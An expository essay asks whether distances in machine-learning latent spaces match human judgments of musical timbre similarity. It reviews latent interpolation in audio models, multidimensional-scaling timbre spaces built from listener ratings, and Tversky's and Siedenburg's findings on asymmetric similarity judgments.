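# Learned latent spaces and human perceived similarity, with musical timbre as the test case

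## Latent spaces, perceived similarity and timbre

Many machine-learning models turn each input, such as a photograph or a recording, into a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the model's latent space. People who use such models often treat distance in this space as a measure of similarity. They assume that two nearby recordings sound alike, and that a point midway between two recordings represents a sound midway between them. Researchers can check these assumptions about human perception wherever people have judged the similarity of the same items. People have made such judgments about musical timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet when both play the same note.

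A musician might load a flute note and a trumpet note into a generative model and move a slider from one to the other. Each slider position corresponds to a point on the straight line between the two notes in the latent space, which the software turns into sound. The musician expects the midpoint to sound halfway between flute and trumpet. *Introducing Latent Timbre Synthesis* (2020) presents a similar tool for composers, who pick two recordings and set a percentage. At 30 percent, the software combines 30 percent of the first sound's latent numbers with 70 percent of the second's. The composer can also draw a curve to change the mixture over the course of the sound, or set the percentage to 120 to go past one recording, away from the other.

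The idea slightly predates that tool. *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders* (2017) decoded the latent midpoints between a bass and a flute and between a flute and an organ. Averaging the recordings only gives two instruments playing at once, but the latent midpoint of bass and flute gave a single note, in which the bass's loudness contour shaped the flute's upper harmonics. In *Neural Music Synthesis for Flexible Timbre Control*, Kim, Bittner and colleagues (2018) had a model learn a position for each instrument and morphed between instruments by moving from one position to another. A fused note can still sound much more like one instrument than the other, so listeners may not hear the latent midpoint as halfway between them.

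### Encoders, decoders and the space between them

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model computes for one input, and the encoder is the part of the model that computes it. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that a waveform holds tens of thousands of samples for every second of sound. The encoder replaces these samples with a much shorter description. A decoder does the reverse and produces audio from a latent point.

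An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to make the output sound match the input sound. In *Timbre Latent Space*, Caillon, Bitton and colleagues (2020) cut instrument recordings into short windows and encode each window separately, so a note becomes a series of latent points. To move between two notes, they blend the two series window by window and decode the result.

A plain autoencoder can place its latent points anywhere, leaving empty regions between them where the decoder has not been trained. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is also trained to keep the points close to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, which is a round cloud that is dense at the centre and thins out evenly. Caillon and colleagues credit this constraint with making the space locally smooth, so that a small step in it makes a small change in the sound. This smoothness makes VAEs a natural choice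 for controlling sound with sliders.

Even a smooth latent space has no labels showing which sounds are where. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) describes how designers of new instruments connect a gesture or a knob to a path through the space, then learn its layout by trial and error. Caillon and colleagues built two interfaces with composers because the individual latent dimensions had no meaning that a musician could recognize.

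Many audio models, such as those that identify instruments or match recordings to written descriptions, have an encoder but no decoder, so they compute embeddings without generating audio. Developers use these embeddings to search sound libraries and to score the output of other models. In these uses too, they treat the distance between two embeddings as a measure of how different the sounds are.

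### What training asks of the distances

None of the usual training objectives contains a term for how different two sounds seem to a person. An autoencoder trained on reconstruction, for example, does well when its output resembles its input, and it can do equally well with its points in very different places, as long as the decoder can turn each point back into the right sound. Suppose a latent space has a single dimension, with the flute at 0, the trumpet at 1 and other sounds in between. If every coordinate is squared and the decoder gets an extra step that takes the square root, every recording comes back exactly as before, so both versions score the same on the training objective. But the midpoint, 0.5, now produces the sound that used to be at about 0.71, much closer to the trumpet.

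The extra condition in a VAE rules out this trick, because squaring changes how the points are spread along the line. In two or more dimensions, however, the points can still be rearranged in many ways. For example, one can rotate each point in the round Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The cloud keeps its shape and a suitable decoder undoes the swirl, but the distances between points at different radii change. According to *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024), one can deform a VAE's latent space almost arbitrarily without changing the distribution of data that the model describes.

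This also happens in practice. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model twice on data about gene activity in cells. Both runs found much the same clusters, but the distances between them changed considerably. If the same holds for music, researchers could trust such a model to group flutes with flutes and trumpets with trumpets, but they would need to see several training runs to know whether its flutes lie nearer to the clarinets or to the trumpets.

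Syrota and colleagues also offer a remedy, which is to measure distance by changes in the decoded output rather than along a straight line in the latent space. They decode the points along a path, add up the small changes in the output, and look for the path with the smallest total. They prove that, under some conditions on the decoder, this length is the same for every model that describes the data equally well. The main condition is that no two latent points give the same output, which an ordinary VAE does not guarantee. This only partly helps the musician, because someone still has to choose how to measure a change in the output, and a length based on spectrogram differences, though stable, may or may not match what people hear.

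A model trained to classify instruments needs embeddings that keep the classes apart, and in theory the best solution spaces them all equally. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, describe this optimum, in which all examples of a class fall on one point and the class averages, measured from their common centre, are equally long and stand at equal angles to one another. With *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages is −1/(*K* − 1). A flute would then be exactly as far from a piccolo as from a snare drum. Koromilas and colleagues stress that ordinary training rarely reaches this optimum, so the embeddings of a real instrument classifier may well keep some degrees of similarity, although the training objective does not reward this.

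Audio-text models learn from recordings paired with captions, commonly through contrastive language-audio pretraining (CLAP). *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto et al., 2025) describes how this training raises the similarity between a recording's embedding and that of its own caption, and lowers its similarity to the captions of other recordings. For a flute recording, a caption about a clarinet and a caption about a slamming door both count as simply wrong. Standard CLAP training doesn't use human ratings, although people interpret the resulting distances as degrees of relevance.

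Captions for training recordings also tend to name the source of a sound without describing how it sounds. Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025), in *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, give the example of a saxophone, which may sound warm, bright or raspy. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that when developers use the same embedding to judge generated music, the score depends on which distinctions the embedding learned.

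Latent distances may still reflect perceived similarity. Sounds that listeners find similar often have similar waveforms, labels and captions, and any of these could bring their embeddings together. Testing whether the distances match perceived similarity requires asking listeners.

### Why timbre makes a good test

McAdams (2019), in *The Perceptual Representation of Timbre*, treats timbre as an attribute or set of attributes that a listener hears in a sound besides its pitch, loudness, perceived duration and position in space. For comparing instruments, timbre can be defined more simply as the quality that makes two sounds of equal pitch, loudness and duration sound different. It includes brightness (a muted trumpet compared with a mellow horn), roughness (a growling tenor saxophone) and the character of the attack (a plucked violin string compared with the slow start of a clarinet).

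McAdams insists that timbre is a perceptual property, not a physical one, which makes the test worth running. Pitch follows a tone's frequency fairly closely, so a researcher could check a model's treatment of pitch against a frequency meter. No such meter exists for timbre, which depends on which frequencies a sound contains, how strong each one is, and how they start and change over time. To represent timbre correctly, a model has to combine these properties roughly as listeners do, and no simple formula specifies in advance how to do that.

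The experiments are also unusually clean. Listeners hear two sounds and rate how different they seem, say from 1 to 9, without having to describe the difference. The experimenters match the sounds in pitch, loudness and duration as far as they can, so that the ratings reflect little except timbre. Ordinary recordings of instruments aren't matched this way, and Deng and colleagues point out that the variation in pitch, dynamics and recording conditions makes timbre hard to isolate.

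Such ratings go back about five decades. According to McAdams, Plomp was the first to apply multidimensional scaling to timbre, in 1970. This method turns the ratings into a map of the sounds. A few years later, Wessel showed that how a sound changes over time matters as well as its spectrum. In 1977, Grey published a map of sixteen instrument tones that is still the most cited of these maps. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) uses 21 datasets from eleven studies published between 1977 and 2020, with a total of 334 sounds and 2,614 rated pairs.

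The set of timbre ratings is tiny by machine learning standards. Tian and colleagues mention an image collection with 4.7 million human judgments. They consider the timbre ratings too few to train a deep network and use them only as a test. This helps because a model cannot have memorized ratings it never saw. Timbre is also a useful test case because models can generate instrument sounds as well as embed them, so researchers can ask the same kind of listener to judge both the known sounds and the sounds in between.

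In all musical instruments, timbre changes with pitch and with how hard the player plays, but ratings of single matched notes leave out most of this variation. McAdams also separates timbre as a cue to what is making the sound from timbre as a quality to compare across sounds. An instrument classifier learns to use the cue, while dissimilarity ratings measure the quality. A poor match between the two might therefore mean only that the model learned a different task.

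### Representational alignment, and three questions

Agreement of this kind is usually called representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, here a model and human listeners, agree on which items are similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as the degree to which two or more systems that process information have similar internal representations, and applies it to pairs of people, to humans and monkeys, and to brains and neural networks. Researchers cannot observe a listener's internal representation directly. They therefore often compare similarity judgments over the same stimuli, as *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) notes. For timbre, they compare listeners' similarity ratings with the distances between the model's embeddings of the same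 recordings. The ratings and distances should show the same pattern of which sounds are near or far from each other, but the underlying coordinates need not match.

In discussions of AI safety, "alignment" more often means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend, or acts on values that people hold. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) treats the alignment of values and the alignment of representations as separate topics. An audio model can arrange instruments just as listeners do without having any goals, and a system that judges similarity as people do could still serve a harmful purpose. Because the two kinds of alignment are different, it is sensible to ask whether one helps with the other, as some researchers do.

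The musician with the slider relies on more than representational alignment. One assumption is that distances in the latent space match perceived similarity. If listeners find an oboe closer to a clarinet than to a trumpet, the oboe's latent point should also be closer to the clarinet's. Testing this requires recordings, listeners' ratings and embeddings, but no generated sound.

If the model's distances do not match listeners' similarity judgements, the model may still extend a concept such as "brass sound" to new sounds as a person would, because its behaviour also depends on the step that turns an embedding into an output. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to two sorting algorithms, quicksort and bubblesort, which work quite differently but return the same list. A classifier on top of an embedding may ignore the directions in which the model and the listeners disagree. But a search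 tool that returns a sound's nearest neighbours uses the distances themselves, so a mismatch can directly affect its results.

A good match does not guarantee that listeners will find the generated intermediates acceptable. A model could get all 120 pairwise distances among sixteen sounds right and still generate sounds between them that nobody has rated, and the decoder can add faults of its own. "Acceptable" is also ambiguous, since a listener may want a sound that lies midway or one that passes for a single believable instrument. An equal mix of the flute and trumpet recordings draws equally on both but sounds like two players. A clean, natural tone from the middle of the slider may sound like one player but be much nearer to the flute.

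## How listeners' ratings become a timbre space

A timbre space is the map that multidimensional scaling (MDS) makes from listeners' ratings of timbre. Researchers then look for acoustic measures that explain the map's dimensions. McAdams, Winsberg and colleagues (1995) used this procedure with 18 sounds and 98 listeners in *Perceptual scaling of synthesized musical timbres*. Their experiment is a good one to follow because they also published the numbers behind their map.

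### Collecting the ratings

Twelve of the 18 synthesized sounds imitated familiar instruments, such as the harp and the clarinet. The other six were hybrids, such as the "vibrone", a cross between a vibraphone and a trombone. Every sound had the same pitch, the E-flat above middle C. The sounds also had to seem equally loud and equally long to a listener, so two of the researchers adjusted them by ear, first separately and then together where they disagreed. The sounds that seemed equally long actually lasted from 495 to 1,096 milliseconds, because they start and fade in different ways.

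Lakatos (2000), in *A common perceptual space for harmonic and percussive timbres*, gave this task to more people. Ten expert listeners matched the loudness of his recordings to that of an English horn. Seven matched the pitch of the clearly pitched sounds to that of the same English horn, choosing among versions a twentieth of a semitone apart, and Lakatos used the average of their choices.

In the 1995 experiment, each listener first heard all 18 sounds to get a sense of the range and practised on 15 pairs. The listener then rated every pair from 1 (very similar) to 9 (very dissimilar), replaying it as often as needed. Each pair came up once, and the computer chose at random which sound to play first. McAdams (1999) reports that his group never found systematic asymmetries when they presented both orders.

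A set of *N* sounds has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 120 pairs for the 16 tones on Grey's 1977 map, 153 for these 18 sounds, and 55,611 for the 334 sounds that Tian and colleagues pooled from earlier studies. A session of 153 pairs took 30 to 45 minutes. At that pace, one listener would need roughly 180 to 270 hours to compare all pairs of the 334 sounds. The pooled ratings cover less than 5 percent of those pairs.

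Elliott and colleagues (2013), who found five dimensions in the timbre of sustained orchestral tones, eased the problem by having each listener rate only some of the pairs. McAdams explains that a variant of MDS combined several people's ratings of each pair into one map. The drawback is that two pairs may get different ratings partly because different people rated them.

Some listeners also rate erratically. Before fitting a map, McAdams and colleagues compared each person's 153 ratings with everyone else's and dropped ten people whose ratings were unlike the rest. Nine were nonmusicians. The tenth was a music student whose ratings ran opposite to most of the others, perhaps because she had reversed the scale. The map therefore describes only the 88 people who rated fairly consistently.

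### From ratings to a map

MDS finds positions whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose listeners rate the difference between sounds A and B as 3, B and C as 4, and A and C as 7. The three sounds fit on a line, with B between the others. If the rating for A and C is only 5, they no longer fit on a line, but they form a right-angled triangle on a flat sheet. With 18 sounds and real listeners, a map of a few dimensions can't reproduce all 153 ratings exactly, so the program adjusts the points to minimize the overall mismatch. Some versions fit only the order of the ratings, placing pairs with higher ratings farther apart.

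The axes of such a basic map are arbitrary. Rotating the whole map by any angle leaves every distance unchanged, so the ratings fit every set of axes equally well. Grey used INDSCAL, a version of multidimensional scaling that assumes all listeners use the same dimensions but weight them differently. These differences in weighting fix the directions of the axes.

McAdams and colleagues used a later version, CLASCAL, which sorts listeners into a few classes and gives each class its own weights. It also allows each sound to have a peculiarity that no other sound in the set shares. For listeners of a given class, the distance between sounds *i* and *j* is

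*d* = √( Σᵣ *w*ᵣ(*x*ᵢᵣ − *x*ⱼᵣ)² + *v*(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ) )

Here *x*ᵢᵣ is the position of sound *i* on dimension *r*, and *w*ᵣ is the weight that the class gives to that dimension. The specificity *s*ᵢ measures how much sound *i*'s own peculiarities set it apart, and *v* is the weight that the class gives to such peculiarities in general.

Two sounds at (0, 0) and (3, 4), with all weights equal to 1 and no specificities, are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart. If one has a specificity of 11, the distance grows to √(25 + 11) = 6. With no specificities but weights of 4 on the first dimension and 0.25 on the second, the distance is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3.

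The same example shows how weights fix the orientation of the axes. Rotating the map so that the second sound lies at (5, 0) leaves the unweighted distance at 5, but the distance with weights of 4 and 0.25 changes to 10. When listeners have different weights, some orientations of the map therefore fit their ratings better than others.

### What listeners weigh differently

In the 1995 data, CLASCAL found five classes of listeners and could assign 84 of the 88 listeners to one of them. Fifty were in two classes that weighted all the dimensions about equally and differed mainly in how they used the rating scale. Another 17 gave most weight to the first dimension, which reflects how suddenly a sound starts. A class of 14 gave more weight to the other two dimensions, which relate to the sound's spectrum.

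The published coordinates and weights place the French horn about 3.4 from the trumpet and 8.5 from the vibraphone for the 17 listeners who attended to the start of the sound. For the 14 who attended to the spectrum, the distances are about 4.6 and 7.4. Both groups hear the horn as closer to the trumpet than to the vibraphone, but the difference is much larger for the first group.

Professionals, amateurs and nonmusicians turned up in nearly every class, so musical training does not seem to explain these differences. Training mainly made people's ratings more consistent. The variance of the ratings around the model's distances was 2.75 for professionals and 3.53 for nonmusicians. Within single classes, which mixed people with different levels of training, the variance was lower still, between 2.41 and 2.72.

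Specificities account for sounds that listeners find unusual in ways particular to each sound. McAdams's *Musical Timbre Perception* gives the example of a harpsichord among winds and strings. The harpsichord's note ends with a slight thump as the mechanism falls back. A specificity increases a sound's distance to every other sound, but it adds most to short distances. The specificity of 11 above turns a distance of 5 into 6, but a distance of 10 into only about 10.5.

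In the 1995 map, the clarinet and the vibrone had the highest specificities. McAdams and colleagues listened informally for the reason and noted the clarinet's hollow sound and a "wobbly double attack" in the vibrone, but they heard nothing remarkable in the trumpet, which also had a fairly high specificity. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the pattern either, because the piano scored high and the obochord, a hybrid of oboe and harpsichord, scored zero.

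### Choosing the number of dimensions

A map with more dimensions can always fit the ratings more closely, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. The older method is to plot the remaining mismatch against the number of dimensions and look for a bend in the curve. McAdams and colleagues point out that real data seldom show a clear bend. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every extra number the model has to estimate, so lower scores are better.

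A map with six dimensions and no specificities had the best score, 42,716 (lower is better). The researchers instead chose a map with three dimensions and specificities, which scored nearly as well, at 42,835, because they could explain its dimensions. Only one dimension of the six-dimensional map corresponded cleanly to a single acoustic measure. Under a related criterion with a smaller penalty, the list of average ratings scored better than any map, which the researchers took as a sign that the data were noisy.

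The claim that timbre has three dimensions depends partly on which dimensions researchers could interpret. That judgment doesn't affect the listeners' ratings, which is a reason to compare a model's distances directly with the ratings rather than with the coordinates of a published map.

### What the dimensions correspond to

MDS produces dimensions without names. To interpret them, researchers compute acoustic measures for each sound and check which measures correlate with the sounds' positions along each dimension. Two measures do so repeatedly.

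Log attack time is the logarithm of the time a sound takes to reach its maximum amplitude. McAdams and colleagues measure that time from the moment the sound passes 2 percent of the maximum. In their set, the vibraphone took 4 milliseconds and the French horn 80. Because of the logarithm, going from 4 to 8 milliseconds counts as much as going from 40 to 80.

The other is the spectral centroid, the average frequency of a sound weighted by amplitude. For a note with harmonics numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is the sum of each harmonic's number times its amplitude, divided by the sum of the amplitudes. Three harmonics of equal amplitude have a centroid of 2. Doubling the amplitude of the third raises the centroid to (1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.25. Multiplying by the frequency of the first harmonic gives a value in hertz. McAdams gives 2.6 for a synthesized trombone and 4.3 for a synthesized oboe, which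 listeners hear as brighter.

On the 1995 map, log attack time and spectral centroid each had a correlation of .94 with a different dimension and explained 88 percent of the variation along it. The third dimension was harder to interpret. Spectral flux, which measures how much the spectrum changes during the note, matched it best, but the correlation was only .54, so it explained 29 percent of the variation.

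The correlation for attack time should be read with some caution. McAdams notes that the sounds form two large clusters along that dimension, roughly the struck or plucked sounds and the blown or bowed ones. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if listeners pay little attention to differences within each. Attack time also had a correlation of .82 with how long a sound stayed near its full level, so we cannot tell from these sounds which of the two listeners used.

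Caclin and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by using purely synthetic sounds, so they could control each property. According to McAdams, they confirmed attack time, spectral centroid and the jaggedness of the spectrum as dimensions. They could not confirm spectral flux, which seemed to lose its influence when the centroid and attack time also varied.

There is also evidence about how perceived brightness scales with the centroid. Almeida and colleagues (2017), whose work McAdams reviews, adjusted a synthesized sound until it seemed twice as bright as a reference. The centroid had to be doubled when the reference centroid was 500 Hz, but multiplied by only about 1.5 when it was 1,380 Hz. A model that measured brightness only in hertz or only by ratios would therefore be somewhat wrong at one end or the other.

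Listeners do not perceive the dimensions as fully independent, although the distance formula treats them that way. In another experiment that McAdams describes, Caclin and colleagues (2007) asked listeners to sort sounds quickly by one property, such as brightness, while a second, such as the attack, also varied. Changes in the second property interfered with sorting for every pair tested.

### Exchanging spectral envelopes

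A correlation between a dimension and the centroid does not show whether listeners respond to the spectrum or to something else that varies with it, since bright instruments may differ from mellow ones in other ways. Grey and Gordon (1978) tested this by changing the sounds.

Grey's 1977 map covered 16 wind and string tones, which he had analysed and rebuilt in simplified form. Musicians rated how similar the tones were, and Grey used INDSCAL to turn their ratings into a space with three dimensions. As McAdams describes it, the first dimension ran from mellow sounds to bright or nasal ones. The second reflected how much the spectrum fluctuated and whether the harmonics started together. The third reflected the strength of the faint, noisy components at the very start of a tone.

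Grey and Gordon picked four pairs of tones that differed mainly on the first dimension, such as the muted trombone and the trumpet, and exchanged the spectral envelopes within each pair. A spectral envelope is the overall pattern of strong and weak frequencies in a sound, like a curve drawn over the tops of its harmonics. Grey and Gordon left the other eight tones unchanged, then collected new ratings and made a new map. On the new map, the two tones in each pair had switched places along the first dimension.

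When the researchers changed the spectral envelope, the sounds moved as the interpretation predicted. This is causal evidence that the envelope determines where a sound falls on that dimension. Few findings about timbre spaces rest on such an intervention.

The exchange does not show which feature of the envelope matters, because the tones swapped the whole curve, including its width and slope as well as its centroid. The correlations give some evidence for the centroid. McAdams and colleagues report that Grey and Gordon's measure of the centroid had a correlation with the first dimension of .94 for the original tones, .92 for the set with exchanged envelopes, and .92 for a set that Grey had made by interpolating acoustically between the originals. So the link between centroid and brightness also held for some in-between sounds, at least those made by that method.

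### Other sounds, other dimensions

A map can only show differences that are present in the sounds. If every tone in a set starts equally fast, attack time cannot appear as a dimension, however much it matters for other sounds. Lakatos examined this with 35 sounds in three sets. He analysed the ratings of 33 listeners, about half of them professional musicians, who rated each set in a separate session. For each map, the table gives the strongest correlation between any dimension and each of the two familiar measures. It omits the signs, which depend only on which way an axis points.

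| Set | Sounds | Dimensions | Log attack time | Log spectral centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winds, strings and keyboards | 17 | 2 | .62 | .92 |
| Percussion | 18 | 3 | .70 | .90 |
| Ten sounds from each | 20 | 2 | .75 | .75 |

Attack time and spectral centroid matched two of the dimensions even for percussion sounds such as cymbals, castanets and bongo drums. The third percussion dimension matched neither of them, nor spectral flux. When McAdams reanalysed the same ratings in 2015, he found two dimensions for the winds and strings but three for the combined set. The additional dimension was spectral density, which was hard to distinguish from noisiness among the percussion sounds. The number of dimensions thus depends on the analysis as well as the sounds.

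The timbre space can also depend on who is listening. Krumhansl (1989) used 21 sounds, including all 18 from the 1995 experiment, but her listeners were nine musicians on the staff of IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris. McAdams and colleagues report that two of her dimensions correlated with two of theirs at .98 and .95. Her remaining dimension matched none of theirs. It followed the irregularity of the spectrum, whereas their remaining dimension loosely followed how the spectrum changed over time.

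The similarities between sounds seem to change less than the dimensions do when other sounds are added. Adding drums to a set of wind instruments could, for example, make a flute and an oboe seem almost the same. McAdams checked for this in his reanalysis. Ten sounds from each of Lakatos's first two sets had also appeared in the combined set, so he could compare the relations among each ten with and without ten very different sounds. He reports that the relations held for every sound except one percussion instrument.

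This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a model against ratings, because a model gives a recording the same embedding whatever other recordings are in the set. If listeners' similarity ratings for a pair of recordings shifted every time the rest of the set changed, no fixed set of embeddings could match them.

However, listeners may have carried earlier judgments into their ratings of the combined set. The same people rated all three sets, and the combined set always came last because Lakatos wanted them to know both kinds of sound equally well by then. They had therefore already rated many of its pairs. A stricter test would have used new listeners who heard only the combined set.

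### Sounds outside the map

According to McAdams, a timbre space models timbre only to the extent that it generalizes to new sounds, other musical contexts and tasks other than rating pairs. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because MDS gives coordinates only to sounds that listeners have rated. To add a nineteenth sound to the 1995 map, listeners would have to compare it with the 18 already there. An encoder, by contrast, turns any recording into a point immediately.

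McAdams and his colleagues tried to supply the missing rule with a formula that estimates the perceived distance between any two sounds from their acoustics alone. It uses four acoustic measures that had matched dimensions in the Krumhansl and 1995 maps (log attack time, spectral centroid, the smoothness of the spectrum and spectral flux). They used the maps to decide how much weight to give each measure. The formula has no term for specificities, so it would miss whatever made the clarinet stand out. It also relied on clean, synthesized notes. McAdams found that the programs for computing the measures sometimes made enormous errors on real recordings, which contain noise and reverberation.

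Matching the notes in pitch and loudness limits the maps too, because a point labelled "oboe" represents a single note at one pitch and dynamic level. A model trained on whole recordings has to place thousands of oboe notes, and the map doesn't show how far apart they should be.

Some predictions about new sounds have nevertheless come true. Kendall and Carterette (1991) recorded pairs of wind instruments playing together and asked listeners to rate how different the pairs sounded. McAdams reports that each pair lay roughly midway between its two instruments on the map. For example, a flute and a saxophone played together would lie about halfway between the two. Listeners have also shown some ability to judge analogies between timbres as the maps predict.

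A hybrid sound can be harder to place than a pair of instruments, because it can be midway between its parents in one respect and still strike listeners as unlike either. On the attack dimension of the 1995 map by McAdams and colleagues, the vibraphone has a coordinate of 3.8, the trombone −2.4 and their hybrid, the vibrone, 0.7, exactly halfway. On the other two dimensions the vibrone lies outside the range between them, and its double attack gave it a specificity as high as the clarinet's.

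A note's position on the map also leaves out much of what makes the note convincing. Lakatos observes that sounds synthesized to vary only along the dimensions found by MDS tend to be artificial and hollow. He bases this on the experience of computer musicians, not on an experiment, but it fits with how MDS works. MDS keeps the few differences that best explain the ratings and discards the rest, including details that a listener may need to hear a real instrument.

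## What similarity judgments contain beyond distance

Both a timbre space and a comparison between ratings and a latent space treat perceived dissimilarity as a distance, which must obey certain rules. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A (symmetry). Going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). No two points are closer together than a point is to itself. If people's judgments break any of these rules, no arrangement of points can reproduce them exactly.

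### Tversky's objections

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned all three rules. His best-known example concerns symmetry. He asked 69 students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Other students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with each pair reversed for half the students. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

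Tversky explained this by describing each object as a set of features instead of a point. In his model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms stand for the features the objects share, those only *a* has and those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient the features are. Suppose the shared features of North Korea and China are worth 4, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 5. People focus on the country they are asked about, so α is larger than β. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and θ is 1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 5 − 1 = −2.

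If a question treats both items alike, α equals β and the model predicts symmetric ratings. Timbre experiments usually ask how different two sounds are, without making either one the subject, and McAdams's report that his group never found systematic asymmetries fits this prediction. The order of the sounds can still affect judgments. Tversky reanalysed an experiment in which 598 people judged whether two Morse code signals were the same. Among 555 pairs of signals of unequal length, 336 received more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 received more when the longer one did.

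Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with the example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Jamaica is like Cuba in location and Cuba was like Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia seem very different. This objection has less force against dissimilarity ratings, because a rating scale has no true zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 7 break the rule, but adding 3 to each gives 5, 5 and 10, which satisfy it. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the ratings, so a comparison that uses only their order is unaffected.

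Context is a bigger problem for fixed embeddings. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. If a model gives each country one fixed point, replacing Poland with Norway cannot change whether Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria.

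Tversky also cites Sjöberg, who found that people rated string instruments as more similar to one another after he added a clarinet to the set. Tversky notes that they may simply have been spreading their ratings over the scale, which would leave the relative distances among the strings much the same. McAdams found that most relations among instruments held when very different sounds were added, which suggests that timbre ratings are closer to this harmless rescaling than to the Austrian example.

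Tversky himself accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others, so timbre researchers need to know when it fails.

### Sounds without a familiar source

Siedenburg, Jones-Mollerup and McAdams (2016) suspected that listeners rate both the sound and the instrument they recognize in it, and tested this in *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre*. This is hard to test with ordinary instruments because, for example, a violin and a cello sound alike and are also both bowed strings. The researchers therefore created sounds that had much of the acoustic variety of real instruments but were hard to identify as any of them.

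The researchers started with 14 recorded notes from instruments such as the trumpet, harp and marimba, each half a second long and at the same pitch. They split each note into 24 frequency bands. Within each band, a sound has an envelope, which is the slower rise and fall of its level, and a fine structure, which is the rapid vibration. They made hybrids, called chimeras, by combining the fine structure of one sound with the envelopes of another. For example, a chimera could have the fine structure of a piano note and the envelopes of a violin note.

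To get less familiar results, the researchers also used a plain electronic tone and six scrambled sounds, each assembled from the bands of four recordings. The full set of 21 sounds gave 441 possible combinations, from which they picked 70 for a familiarity test.

Fifteen listeners, most with years of musical training, heard the 70 new sounds and the 14 recordings. For each, they chose one of eight answers: six instrument names, unidentifiable, or not on the list. They then rated its familiarity from 1 to 5. On average, they named 73 percent of the recordings correctly, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Many of the new sounds still resembled an instrument. For 29 of the 70, the most common answer was an instrument on the list, usually one used to make the sound.

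Sounds that more listeners called unidentifiable also received lower familiarity ratings, with a correlation of −.88. The researchers kept the 14 least familiar sounds, whose average ratings ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, compared with 3.1 to 4.8 for the recordings.

In the main experiment, 24 musicians rated the dissimilarity of pairs of sounds from 1 to 9 in three sets: the 14 recordings, the 14 chimeras, and a mixed set with seven of each. Each listener heard each pair in only one order, and the researchers balanced the orders across listeners. A new group of 24 musicians then rated every pair of the mixed set in both orders.

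Both groups rated a recording and a chimera as more dissimilar when the chimera came first (*p* < .001 in each group), an effect that no symmetric distance can reproduce. Order made no reliable difference when both sounds were recordings or both were chimeras.

Listeners rated two sounds as more similar when the familiar one came first. Tversky's account predicts the opposite if the first sound is like the subject of a sentence. Siedenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners may hear the second sound in relation to the first, which would make the first sound the reference. But this should also produce an asymmetry for pairs of recordings, and they found none. They leave open whether the order changes what people hear or only how they choose a rating.

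Listeners also agreed much less about mixed pairs. In the first group, the correlation between two listeners' ratings averaged 0.6 to 0.8 for the three full sets and for pairs of the same kind within the mixed set. For pairs of a recording and a chimera, it fell to about 0.3 in both groups. The researchers conclude that listeners no longer shared a frame of reference. One person might compare the brightness of the two sounds, while another might give a high rating because one is clearly a trumpet and the other is unrecognizable.

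This matters for generative models, because a sound decoded from a latent point between a flute and a trumpet may also not belong to any familiar instrument. Comparing it with a real flute would then be like rating one of these mixed pairs. Ratings of real instruments alone may poorly predict how people make that comparison, and people may disagree more about it.

### Rating the instrument as well as the sound

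Siedenburg and colleagues then asked whether knowledge of instruments also affects ratings of ordinary recordings. They computed 34 acoustic measures for each of the 14 recordings, including attack time and spectral centroid, and calculated how much the two sounds in each pair differed on each measure. They used these differences to predict the average ratings with partial least-squares regression, which condensed the overlapping measures into two combined ones.

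They also described each pair by four yes-or-no differences that require no acoustic analysis:

- whether the instruments belong to different families, such as brass and woodwinds;
- whether one makes a sustained sound and the other an impulsive one, such as a pluck;
- whether players excite them differently, by plucking, striking, bowing or blowing;
- whether different things vibrate, namely a string, an air column or a bar.

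The acoustic measures alone explained 79 percent of the variation in the ratings (*R*² = 0.79). Adding the four categories raised this to 88 percent, a statistically significant improvement. For the categories alone, the article gives 70 percent in one passage and 77 percent in another.

Two pairs of instruments show what the categories added. The acoustic model predicted a larger difference between the marimba and the vibraphone, both percussion instruments with struck bars, than listeners judged there to be. It predicted too small a difference between the harp and the trumpet, which share none of the four categories. Listeners seem to have based their ratings partly on what they knew or inferred about the source of each sound.

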